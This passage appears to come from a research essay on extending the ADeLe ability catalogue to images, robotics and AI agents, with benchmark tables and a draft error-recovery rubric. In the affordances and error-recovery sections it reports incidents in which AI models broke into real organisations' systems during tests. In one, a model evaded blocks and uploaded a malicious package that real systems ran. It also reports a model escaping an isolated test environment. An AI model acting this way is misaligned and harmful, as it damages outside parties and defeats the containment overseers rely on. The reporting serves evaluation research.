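The first bracket is the loss from reading. The second is what they call the reasoning-access gap, the loss that remains even though the model can extract the problem from the image. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on seven models. In the table, the rows for MATH-500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems) come from Lau and colleagues, and those for GSM8K (school-level word problems) come from Sun and colleagues. The figures are percentages of correct answers and differences in percentage points.

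| Model | Problems | Text | Transcription | Image | Reading loss | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MATH-500 | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MATH-500 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.8 | 30.7 | −1.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K | 95.8 | 68.2 | 96.5 | 27.7 | −28.4 |

In the first three rows, the models could read the problems and solve them, but did worse when they had to do both at once. A low score for either perception or reasoning would misdescribe this. The last row shows that the method can mislead. GPT-5.2 did as well from images as from text, but the formula gives it a large reading loss because something went wrong in the transcription step, which it didn't need.

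Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on images came despite a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly and most of its errors were bound to fall among them. It also got about 122 problems wrong as text, against 144 as images, so the change of format added a net total of about 22 errors. Misreading did make errors more likely. The model answered 11 of the 16 mistranscribed problems wrongly, compared with 27% of the others.

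The gap persists in newer models. Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That comparison had no transcription condition, so misreading may explain some of the loss.

The two teams disagree about the cause. Sun and colleagues examined over 5,000 errors and found that most models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when the problem came as an image, skipping the intermediate steps. Calculation and formatting errors increased, but conceptual errors didn't. For a catalogue, this is closer to a propensity than to a missing capability. Lau and colleagues, however, told their models to reason in every condition, and report that differences in answer length don't explain the gap they found between text and images. That instruction may partly explain why Qwen3-VL-8B lost only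 about 5 points in their study but 63 in Sun and colleagues' study, though the problems differed too. Sun and colleagues also closed the gap by fine-tuning models on the models' own text-mode solutions, paired with images. If so little training removes a weakness, it probably shouldn't become a permanent entry in a catalogue.

### Designing the pairs

Rendering choices can also produce gaps. Sun and colleagues found that the font alone could change accuracy by up to 38 points, with handwriting lowering it most. In a smaller check, two models transcribed the handwriting with word error rates of only 0.9% to 6.1%, so illegibility doesn't explain the drop. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K when the image contained both the instruction and the problem, but 4.5% when the instruction came as text and the problem as an image. An evaluator who tested only the second arrangement might have concluded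 that the model could barely read images. Each pair should therefore have several renderings.

*TokenSwap* (2026) is a benchmark that replaces words in a question with matching pictures. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by around 20 with more. To check whether the extra image input caused the drop, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy then stayed within a point of the text-only score.

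Text isn't always the easier format, either. On questions about scientific articles, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from extracted text and 77.3% from images of the pages. *SEAM* (2025), which pairs written notations with equivalent pictures, describes a model that miscounted carbon atoms because it split the written formula wrongly. A drawing of the molecule avoids that problem. An evaluator who takes text as the baseline would mistake the error in reading the formula for weak chemistry.

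The pairs should cover hard reasoning as well as simple recognition. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares text with images of the same text. The model Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions and 9.4 on reasoning questions when it read the text as an image, so a test with only perception questions would have missed most of the drop.

Pairing also makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a model solves 45 of 500 problems only as text and 22 only as images, a gap of 4.6 points. With b and c for those two counts and n for the number of problems, the standard error is

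√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. If the text and image versions were unrelated sets of 500 problems with similar accuracy, it would be about 2.8 points, and the gap could plausibly be chance.

### Which abilities return

For images and sound, the obvious candidates are visual and auditory processing, which ADeLe dropped from the older list of 14 abilities. Covering robots would mean restoring sensorimotor interaction and the full version of navigation. Tolan and colleagues kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Vision and reasoning are separate by this test, since a text-only model may reason well without seeing, and a barcode scanner reads images without reasoning. Vision and hearing are separate too. But the test is lenient enough to admit smell, which the list omits as less representative than sight and hearing, so a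 new dimension should also have to improve predictions.

Tolan and colleagues counted an ability as required only if a task was impossible without it. All six of their annotators said that carrying heavy loads requires sensorimotor interaction and navigation, and none said that it requires visual processing. A visual rubric needs to apply the same test, so that a question about a photograph has a visual demand of 0 if the caption contains the answer.

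The levels are harder to extend, because ADeLe ties them to how rare success is among people, and most people see very well. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao et al., 2026) tested skills that a robot needs, such as pointing at the right object in a photo. Five volunteers averaged 89.4% on a subset of the items, while GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 52% on the full test. If 89% of people can do a task, there is a 99% chance that at least one of two random people will succeed, which puts the task between levels 0 and 1. Most of the difference between these models and people would therefore fall at the bottom of the scale. A visual rubric could instead use physical features, such as blur, clutter and how much of an object is hidden, but then level 3 in vision would no longer be about as demanding as level 3 in logic.

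The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine five-level scales. They run from long-solved problems at level 1 to full human equivalence at level 5. On the vision scale, a level-1 system does one task in tightly controlled conditions, such as scanning barcodes. Higher levels require more kinds of scene, more tasks and more tolerance of changes in lighting and appearance. Of the 120 computer-vision applications rated for the scale, half were at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The assessment also covered 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analysing motion. The OECD puts the best vision systems of November 2024 at level 3.

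These levels describe systems, so they don't translate directly into demand levels for test items. A single photograph has no variety of lighting, so a rubric for test items would have to grade how bad its lighting is. The OECD also gives vision its own scale while including the number of modalities a system handles in the language scale, from text only at level 1 to all modalities at level 4. Progress in reading images could therefore raise both ratings.

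### Revising the existing rubrics

Some changes are simple, such as rewording ADeLe's rubric for volume. It measures the time a competent person needs to "read and complete" a task, and changing this to "take in and complete" would cover recordings too. But a task's level can still depend on its format. A 15-minute interview is at level 3 as a recording, while its transcript takes perhaps nine minutes to read and may be at level 2.

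The anchor examples for spatio-physical reasoning need more work because several depend on the reader building a picture from words. In one level 4 example, the reader has to work out where a safe is in relation to a desk from a detective novel's description of the room. With a floor plan, the same question is close to level 1, where the relationships are static and visible. So annotators can't copy the whole profile from one format to the other. Knowledge demands should carry over, but annotators need to rate spatial reasoning, attention and volume again.

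The annotator also has to perceive the item. A model that overlooks a small label in a diagram may rate the diagram as easier than it is, and the models under test may miss the same label. One safeguard is to take the knowledge levels from the text version and have people check a sample of the perception levels. Results from a related task suggest that models may agree with people less often here than in text-only annotation. In *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026), a language model graded generated text, images, audio and video against written criteria. Its verdicts matched those of people on 70.8% of outputs, ranging from 66.5% for images to 74.4% for video. Chance agreement was near 50%. Some of the disagreement came from the criteria, but the grader also made plain errors, such as taking a 30-second recording to be 20 seconds long.

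### Scoring inputs and outputs separately

A model may understand speech but be unable to produce it, so a single score for "audio" would hide a large difference between the two abilities. ADeLe separates comprehension from expression, but from level 2 upwards its anchors for expression cover only expression in words.

The Modality Maturity Index covers text, images, audio, video and documents as both inputs and outputs. In one of its 893 prompts, the user asks to be talked through an omelette recipe, so the response should include audio. The full score grades the content of each expected output and counts a missing output as zero. Because models returned so few of the expected outputs, Patel and colleagues report a presence score from 0 to 100, which ignores whether the content is correct. This score combines the share of expected formats that a model returned (recall) with the share of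 returned formats that were expected (precision). A link to a suitable video counts as a video. The last column below divides recall by the share of prompts that didn't fail at the input stage.

| Model | Presence score | Inputs that failed | Recall | Recall on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 30.1% | 33.8% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27.2 | 8.2% | 25.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4 | 8.0% | 23.6% | 26% |
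| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.3 | 36.5% | 15.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 | 37.0% | 14.5% | 23% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well above Claude Opus 4.6, but most of the difference came from prompts that Claude's interface didn't accept. On the other prompts, the two models were only a few points apart.

Much of this depends on the tools a system has. When the researchers gave three models (two of them newer) tools for generating images, audio and video, the models produced 71% of the expected outputs, compared with about a quarter in the main test. A catalogue would do better to record which formats a system can accept and return, whether it tends to choose the right one, and how good the content is, and to include only the last in the ability profile.

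### Physical action

With manipulation, the choice between format and capability disappears. A model can explain how to crack an egg, but the explanation isn't another version of cracking it, so manipulation needs its own dimension. The OECD's scale offers possible anchor examples:

| Level | Typical manipulation task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from fixed locations into cases |
| 2 | Picking up toy blocks and putting them in a container |
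| 3 | Setting a table |
| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher |
| 5 | Helping a person to dress |

The OECD rated the best robots of November 2024 at level 2. Its expert found 11 suitable benchmark tasks, but none covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. A reviser could therefore write rubrics for those levels but would have trouble finding enough tasks for the test battery.

The OECD's separate scale for robotic intelligence seems less suitable for a catalogue because it combines task complexity, uncertainty, social interaction, ethics and other factors. Readers can't tell from a low level which of these the system had difficulty with.

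BEAR breaks physical tasks down further, with 4,469 items covering 14 skills, including pointing, predicting the path of a gripper, planning a route and choosing the next action. It also has 35 longer episodes from a simulated home. To put an apple in the sink, for example, a model has to choose its next action, find the sink, plan a path to it and predict the movement that places the apple inside. A model completes an episode only if it gets every step right, so one that gets each of six independent steps right 80% of the time would complete only 26% of such episodes. The step-by-step results are more informative because they show which skills a model fails at. Pointing, drawing boxes around objects and spatial reasoning accounted for 88% of GPT-4o's failures in the episodes.

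When Qi and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors across all the skills, 54.8% were perceptual, 22.4% were reasoning errors, and the rest were mixed. This is compatible with the finding that models read images correctly and then fail to reason about them, because that finding came from printed text on a white background, which is about as easy to perceive as an image can be. BEAR uses real scenes and video. Rendered text can test whether a model reasons as well from images as from text, but testing its perception requires photographs, diagrams and recordings.

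In BEAR's main test, models answer by choosing an option or marking a place in an image, so it doesn't measure motor control, such as making a robot arm hold a cup. The results also depend on which software tools a model can use. GPT-5's score rose by about 9 points when it had tools that located objects and mapped their positions.

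## Extending the catalogue to agents and their tools

An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and calls it again after each step until the work is done. An evaluator can profile the model alone or the whole system, which also includes the scaffold and the agent's permissions. These permissions determine, for example, which files the agent may change and which actions need a person's approval.

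*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, rated from 0 to 5, is how much an agent can affect its surroundings. An agent with a limited set of actions is at level 1 in a simulation and level 3 in the physical world, so connecting a model to real machinery instead of a simulation can raise the agent's efficacy by two levels without changing the model.

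A company choosing a customer-service agent needs a profile of the system it would buy. Someone comparing models has to run them all in the same scaffold, or else correct for the differences. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to make that correction with public results from four coding benchmarks. They gave every model, scaffold and task a number and assumed that the numbers simply add up:

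P(success) = σ(model + scaffold − task)

Here σ is the standard logistic function. If a model has an ability of 1.0 and a task has a difficulty of 1.2, the chance of success is 57% with a scaffold worth +0.5 and 33% with one worth −0.5.

To test this, Ge and colleagues predicted the results of agents whose model and scaffold each appeared in the training data, but never together. The simple sum reached an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues for agents to fix) and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a computer terminal). A baseline that predicted each task's average success rate scored 0.852 and 0.839, while a model fitted to all the data, including the held-out results, scored 0.949 and 0.935. If that model's scores are taken as the ceiling, the simple sum achieved over 80% of the possible improvement over the baseline on both benchmarks.

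The method can't handle an entirely new model or scaffold, and Ge and colleagues warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. Each scaffold also gets only one number, which can't show that one scaffold helps mainly with memory and another with arithmetic. A catalogue could reasonably publish each model's profile in a named reference scaffold and add a separate profile for any pairing that does much better or worse than the sum predicts.

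### A separate record for affordances

Internet access, a code interpreter and write access to a database are affordances, and they belong in a record beside the ability profile. If internet access were an ability, a model's score would drop to zero whenever it lost its connection. Levels would also be hard to define, since ADeLe's levels depend on how many people can do a task, and getting a connection doesn't make a person more skilled.

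Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 show why the record matters. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts given to the Claude models described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and it later found a fourth. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

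The break-ins relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In a sealed environment, models with the same abilities would have affected nobody outside it. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic said it believed the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

But an ability can sometimes create an affordance. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out that the Claude models needed no such exploit because they already had internet access. For a model with strong hacking skills, "no internet access" therefore assumes that the environment is well sealed.

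The record also needs to distinguish what evaluators intended from what was actually available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. There, the evaluators had given it access on purpose. A record that just says "internet: yes" would make the two cases look alike, and one based on the prompts would have been wrong about the Irregular exercises. I would include the intended access, what the prompt told the model, and the result of an actual connection test. Other useful entries are the tools and their versions, credentials, storage that outlasts a session, limits on time and money, and actions that need approval. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own list of affordances.)

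The models' affordances made the outside effects possible, but they don't explain why the models kept going. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three had the same affordances, so the difference probably reflects their propensities.

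### One task with and without tools

Tools also change what a task demands. Suppose a bank lends €286,400 over 23 years at 4.35% a year, and the question is how much the borrower has to pay each month in equal instalments. With a monthly rate of r = 0.0435/12, the answer is

286,400 × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−276) ≈ €1,643.66

Without tools, the model has to remember or derive the formula and calculate a 276th power accurately. Now suppose it has a toolbox of 30 financial functions. It no longer has to do the arithmetic, but it has to choose the function for equal instalments over similar ones for interest-only loans or equal repayments of principal, and notice that the function expects a monthly rate. The demand profiles might look like this (the levels are my own estimates, and the other dimensions hardly change):

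| Dimension | No tools | 30 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4 | 2 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 3 | 2 |
| Identifying relevant information | 1 | 3 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 2 |
| Volume, under the current rubric | 2 | 2 |
| Volume, counting only the tools available | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in quantitative reasoning and 2 in identifying relevant information, and its success curves have steepness k = 1. Without tools, it has a 27% chance of meeting the demand for quantitative reasoning and a 73% chance of meeting the demand for identifying relevant information. With the toolbox, these chances become 73% and 27%. The model is now likely to fail by choosing the wrong function instead of by making an arithmetic error. A plain calculator would have helped more, since it removes most of the arithmetic and adds few options to choose between.

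The Volume rubric needs a small correction. Zhou and colleagues ask annotators to assume that the person doing the task has all the necessary tools, so the loan question gets the same level in both versions. For agents, the rubric should refer instead to the tools in the affordance record.

Annotators therefore have to rate a task together with its tools. Repeating all of ADeLe's annotations for every set of tools would be wasteful, so it makes sense to define a few standard sets and re-rate only the dimensions the tools could affect.

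The prompt alone may also give an annotator too little information to rate a task. An annotator who reads "fix this bug" without seeing the code can't know how hard the bug is to find. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate coding tasks on features such as how easy it is to verify a solution. When the rater saw only the problem statement, predictions for new tasks on SWE-bench Verified had an AUROC of 0.786. When it also saw the code repository, the tests and a reference solution, AUROC rose to 0.845. The gain was slightly larger on one of the other three benchmarks and smaller on the other two, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it was only 0.010.

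### What published agent catalogues contain

Several teams have listed agent capabilities, but many of the entries don't fit on an ability scale. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which helps organisations manage the risks of the agents they deploy. It has 13 capabilities in three groups: cognitive (planning, delegation and tool use), interaction (such as computer use and business transactions) and operational (such as running code).

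Khoo and colleagues define a capability as an action that a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. They classify tools, memory and access controls as affordances, yet their list of capabilities includes "internet and search access" and "official communication", which means publishing on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. Most language models can write a press release, so an agent with this capability differs in having permission to publish it. Listing such permissions makes sense for managing risk, because removing an agent's access to payments prevents it from making a wrong payment. In a catalogue like ADeLe, these entries would go into the affordance record.

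*AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) lists ten capabilities for training and testing agents: task understanding, information gathering, planning and decision making, state management, tool use, programming, data analysis, document handling, interactive collaboration, and reliability and safety. It keeps these separate from eight difficulty factors, such as vague goals or contradictory sources. For example, it treats evidence scattered across many long documents as a difficulty factor, not as part of the document handling capability.

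All the labels are yes or no. A task with three steps and one with 300 can both have the label "planning", so the labels can't produce a success curve like ADeLe's. The difficulty factors could still help a reviser write the levels of a rubric.

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) defines eight dimensions, each with levels running from "non-agentic" to "general intelligence". The levels describe systems, so an annotator couldn't use them to rate a task.

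The table shows where five often-proposed capabilities appear in three of the catalogues.

| Candidate | ADeLe v1.0 | Khoo and colleagues | *AgentOmnia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Partly in logical reasoning and critical thinking | Own entry | Own entry, with decision making |
| Error recovery | Partly in critical thinking | Partly in planning | In reliability and safety |
| Tool selection | Mostly in identifying relevant information | In tool use | In tool use |
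| Delegation | In mind modelling and verbal expression | Own entry | No entry; collaboration is closest |
| Memory over long tasks | Partly in attention | A component of the agent | In state management |

### Which candidates are new?

Error recovery has the best claim to a new dimension. ADeLe's critical thinking processes include monitoring one's own reasoning, but recovering from an error also involves noticing that an action has failed, working out what it changed and undoing the damage. The entry should leave out safety, which *AgentOmnia* puts under the same heading. Before uploading its package, Mythos 5 needed an email address, for which it needed a phone number, for which it needed money. When it couldn't get any, it backtracked and found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. That is impressive recovery and very unsafe behaviour, and a combined score would hide both. (Writing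 the full rubric is a separate job.)

It is less clear whether planning needs its own dimension. Logical reasoning in ADeLe already includes applying procedures and making decisions, and many planning puzzles require little else. But agents often have to choose an action before they know the result of the previous one, and the existing definitions don't clearly cover that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of goal complexity, which run from pursuing a single goal directly to balancing and sequencing many subgoals, would be a useful starting point for a rubric. The highest level also includes generating new goals without limit, which is partly a propensity, so the rubric should leave that out. I expect planning to correlate strongly with logical reasoning, so a reviser should add it only if it improves predictions.

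Tool selection probably doesn't need its own entry yet. In the loan example, the higher levels for identifying relevant information and verbal comprehension already reflect the need to read 30 descriptions and pick one. If models repeatedly choose the wrong tool on tasks where their profiles predict success, that would be a reason to reconsider.

Having other agents to delegate to is an affordance, but delegating well requires an agent to work out what another agent knows and can do, give it clear instructions and check the result. ADeLe's mind modelling and verbal expression dimensions cover the first two of these, and its critical thinking dimension partly covers the third. But its battery has few items that demand much mind modelling or verbal expression, so the first step is to add such items.

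Memory involves both affordances and abilities. The size of a notes file belongs in the affordance record, while deciding what to write down and keeping track of what has changed are abilities. Wissuchek and Zschech began with memory as a dimension but dropped it because a system can have short-term and long-term memory at once, so the categories weren't mutually exclusive. A narrower entry for tracking the state of a task would avoid this problem. To test it, an evaluator could give several models the same notes file and vary how many facts change during the task while keeping the task the same length.

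### Long tasks and hard plans

Agents can work for many hours, but completing a long task doesn't necessarily show planning ability. ADeLe already measures length through volume, regardless of difficulty. Each level covers ten times as much time as the one before, from 1 to 10 minutes at level 2 to over 1,000 minutes (more than 16 hours) at level 5+.

Tasks at the same level for volume can need different amounts of planning, as two of the rubric's examples for 5+ show. One is checking more than 2,000 simple geography exercises, which takes a long time but almost no planning. The other is organising a three-day workshop for 100 people, with 15 speakers and six meals, where many decisions depend on each other. A scheduling puzzle might take an expert only eight minutes, which puts it at level 2 for volume, but still require the solver to think many steps ahead.

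Long tasks are hard to complete without mistakes, even when each step is easy. If an agent checks each geography exercise correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 14% chance of getting all 2,000 right (0.999^2000). If it finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance rises to 82%. Failure on a long task may therefore reflect small slips or poor error recovery instead of poor planning. To separate these explanations, a test battery needs both long tasks that are easy to plan and short tasks that are hard to plan.

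The volume scale also needs more levels for agents. If the existing pattern continues, level 6 would begin at 10,000 minutes, or about four 40-hour weeks, and level 7 at 100,000 minutes, which is most of a working year. The levels should still refer to a person's time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, but we can't infer from this how long a competent person would need for the same exercises.

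### Do agents need new dimensions?

If ordinary test questions predict how well models do as agents, the case for new dimensions is weaker. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PACE* with 14 models, four agentic benchmarks and 19 cheaper, non-agentic ones. For each agentic benchmark, they selected 100 non-agentic questions and fitted a regression to predict a model's benchmark score from its answers. They left out one model at a time, selected the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and then predicted the missing model's score.

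| Benchmark | What the agent does | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions with web browsing and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software issues | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes issues that include images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
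| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

These predictions are good, and they cost about a hundredth as much as running a comparably accurate sample of the agentic tasks. Their accuracy suggests that much of the difference between models on agentic benchmarks also shows up in simpler tests. But a question can be a good predictor without requiring the same abilities as the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, which is text-only, 65 of the 100 selected questions involved images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions, along with some on information retrieval, best distinguished the strongest models from each other.

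The study also provides little evidence about error recovery. Only two of the 19 non-agentic benchmarks cover it, and for three of the four agentic benchmarks, only two or three of the selected questions came from those two. If models that reason well also tend to recover well, reasoning questions will predict the agentic scores anyway. The predictions could then fail for a new model that reasons well but recovers badly. Song and colleagues caution that prediction errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used. All the agents ran in the same scaffold, so the results don't show what happens when the tools change.

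Ge and colleagues' results are more compatible with the catalogue missing some dimensions. When they predicted success on individual tasks from a benchmark that wasn't in the training data, their best AUROC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, and 0.743 for GSO, which tests making programs faster. A model with access to the results reached about 0.91 on both. The task descriptions may omit some important demands, but the ratings may also be inaccurate, or the relationship between features and difficulty may differ between benchmarks.

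The Huawei team's training raised its model's pass rate on a set of difficult agent tasks from 9% to 37%, with gains on all ten capabilities. This doesn't settle whether the capabilities are separate either, because the training could have improved each of them individually or improved one general ability that they mostly reflect.

None of these studies compares predictions with and without a new graded dimension. SWE-bench Verified would be a convenient benchmark for testing an error-recovery dimension this way, because public data already show which agents solved which tasks, and a reviser could limit the comparison to agents that share a scaffold.

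## Writing a rubric for a newly appearing capability

Testing whether error recovery should be its own dimension requires a rubric for it. ADeLe's 18 rubrics provide a structure to copy, and a few of their examples show what to avoid.

### Drafting the text

The definition should describe what a task requires without naming a current system or benchmark. "Fixing problems that defeat today's coding agents" would cover fewer tasks as those agents improved. ADeLe's atypicality rubric has a mild form of this problem. Zhou and colleagues tell annotators to rate any task found in a standard test or benchmark below level 5, so an original puzzle would drop a level once someone put it, unchanged, in a benchmark. That makes sense for a dimension about exposure, but it would be a defect in a rubric for reasoning.

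The definition also needs to state what the dimension excludes and, ideally, name the dimension that covers each excluded case. For example, ADeLe's logic rubric covers only deduction, and induction falls under the conceptualisation rubric. Its applied sciences rubric places understanding a chemical reaction under natural sciences, and using that knowledge to manufacture drugs under applied sciences.

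Level 0 should mean that the task doesn't require the capability at all, however hard it is in other ways. One of ADeLe's level-0 anchors for applied sciences is a difficult geometry problem about angle bisectors. Without such examples, annotators may give 0 to any easy task, and then tasks that need a little of the capability get the same score as tasks that need none.

The other levels should describe the task, as in "the cause lies several steps back", and not the performer, as in "most people would struggle". This is harder for some dimensions than others. In one anchor of ADeLe's rubric for calibrating knowns and unknowns, respondents have to say something that shows their level of Estonian. This presupposes that they know a bit of the language, and the task is different for someone who knows none. Zhou and colleagues stopped the scale at 5 because both people and language models find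 finer distinctions difficult with a single rubric.

Anchor examples should come from several domains, or annotators may learn to associate a topic with a level. ADeLe's level-4 anchors for critical thinking involve a school's lunch break, a comparison of teaching methods and bread prices in the French Revolution. Taking anchors from outside the test battery also helps. One ADeLe anchor is producing a molecule that fits a description, a task also found in the ADeLe battery. Annotators will probably find items that resemble an anchor easier to rate than unfamiliar ones, so accurate ratings on them are weaker evidence that the rubric works elsewhere.

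### A rubric for error recovery

The following rubric is an illustration that nobody has tested. A real one would have about three anchors per level.

> This rubric assesses how much a task requires the respondent to notice that an earlier step has failed, find the cause, and repair the work so that it can still reach its goal. It counts only failures that are in the starting material or that will happen to anyone who does the task. It does not count mistakes that a careful respondent would avoid, judgements about work the respondent does not have to repair, specialist knowledge, or the time the task takes.

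| Level | What the task requires | Anchor example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | No recovery | Translate a long legal contract from Finnish into Japanese. |
| 1 (very low) | Correcting one step after a message that identifies the mistake | Submit an online form that has marked the postcode as one digit short. |
| 2 (low) | Finding the cause of an obvious failure in the last step or two, and redoing that step | Finish a cabinet whose drawer won't close. (The last step fitted one runner upside down.) |
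| 3 (intermediate) | Noticing a failure that nothing points out, tracing it back several steps, and redoing the work that depended on it | Write a club's annual report from its cash book and bank statements. (In March, the treasurer entered a payment of €630 as €360, which made three later totals wrong.) |
| 4 (high) | Choosing between several plausible causes, and undoing effects that have spread while keeping later work that is sound | Repair a clinic's booking system that sends some reminders to the wrong people. (Two days ago, a data import merged patients with the same name. Staff have made 140 valid bookings since.) |
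| 5+ (very high) | Working from incomplete or conflicting evidence when the original state is lost and a repair can do further damage | Rescue a ten-year medical study after a freezer failed at an unknown time and spoiled an unknown share of its blood samples. (The samples are irreplaceable, and every test uses some up.) |

The rule about which failures count keeps the demand the same for all agents. The treasurer has already made the mistake, so the report requires the same recovery from every agent. The drawback is that the rubric doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes.

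The notes in brackets are for the annotator only. Without them, the club's report looks like level 0. The level also depends on the available tools. If the clinic's software can reverse an import without losing later bookings, the repair may be only level 2.

Recovery differs from critical thinking, the closest existing dimension, in that it requires repairing the error. Judging whether a ten-line proof is valid requires critical thinking but no recovery. Completing the proof when line 4 is wrong also requires recovery, at about level 3. The boundary with calibrating knowns and unknowns is similar. In one of that rubric's anchors, the respondent must add 164,942 and 26,250,737 and say whether they think the answer is right. Someone who gets the sum wrong and admits it has met that demand, but would have to redo the sum to show recovery.

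Recovery is probably only partly separate from critical thinking. Many tasks need a lot of critical thinking and no recovery, but it is hard to invent a level-4 recovery task that needs little critical thinking, because choosing between possible causes is a form of analysis. The new dimension could still be useful, since it distinguishes two tasks at level 4 for critical thinking when only one involves a repair.

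Length is easier to separate from recovery. Checking 2,000 geography exercises is level 5+ for volume but level 0 for recovery, because the checker doesn't have to repair anything. In a spreadsheet with 12 formulas, one converts miles to kilometres the wrong way and throws off the final total. A competent person might fix it in five minutes, so the task is level 2 for volume but level 3 for recovery.

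### What gives the levels their meaning

So far, the levels for error recovery are only ranked by difficulty relative to each other, so a 3 for recovery may not be about as demanding as a 3 for logic. ADeLe's levels are meant to be comparable across dimensions because they reflect how few people succeed at each level, and a drafter could try to set the recovery levels by the same standard.

Suppose that a representative sample of adults tries the tasks for levels 1 to 3, and that 80%, 45% and 12% succeed. ADeLe's criterion is the smallest l for which a group of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who succeeds. For the third task, the chances for groups of 10 and 100 are

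1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.72 and 1 − 0.88^100 ≈ 1.00

so the task belongs at level 2. The other two both belong at level 1. The drafter would have to merge the first two levels and find harder tasks for level 3. The tasks should also require little specialist knowledge, because people who have never seen a cash book may fail at the club's report for that reason alone.

ADeLe's own levels may not meet this standard. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used ADeLe's rubrics to annotate text-only questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the ICAR reasoning tests. Language models then estimated, from the recorded results, what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. For each group of dimensions, the researchers calculated a base, the factor by which success becomes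 rarer from one level to the next. The last column below shows what each base implies over three levels.

| Dimensions | Base | Success becomes rarer over three levels by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 4,900 |
| *ADeLe's assumption* | *10* | *1,000* |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | 1 |

If these figures are right, moving from level 1 to level 4 means something very different for volume than for knowledge. Romero and colleagues consider the metacognition and knowledge scales well calibrated. That seems too favourable, because the factor for knowledge is 130 instead of 1,000.

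But the estimates are unreliable. To test the method, the researchers had the models predict a full sample's success rates from those of a subgroup. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for reusing the subgroup's rates. On TIMSS, the models' predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroup's unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment apparently made the predictions worse. Nobody has data to check the much larger adjustment to the world's population. Guessing may also have lowered some of the bases, because it raises success rates on hard multiple-choice questions. For now, a new rubric can adopt the base of 10 as a convention, as long as it isn't presented as a measurement.

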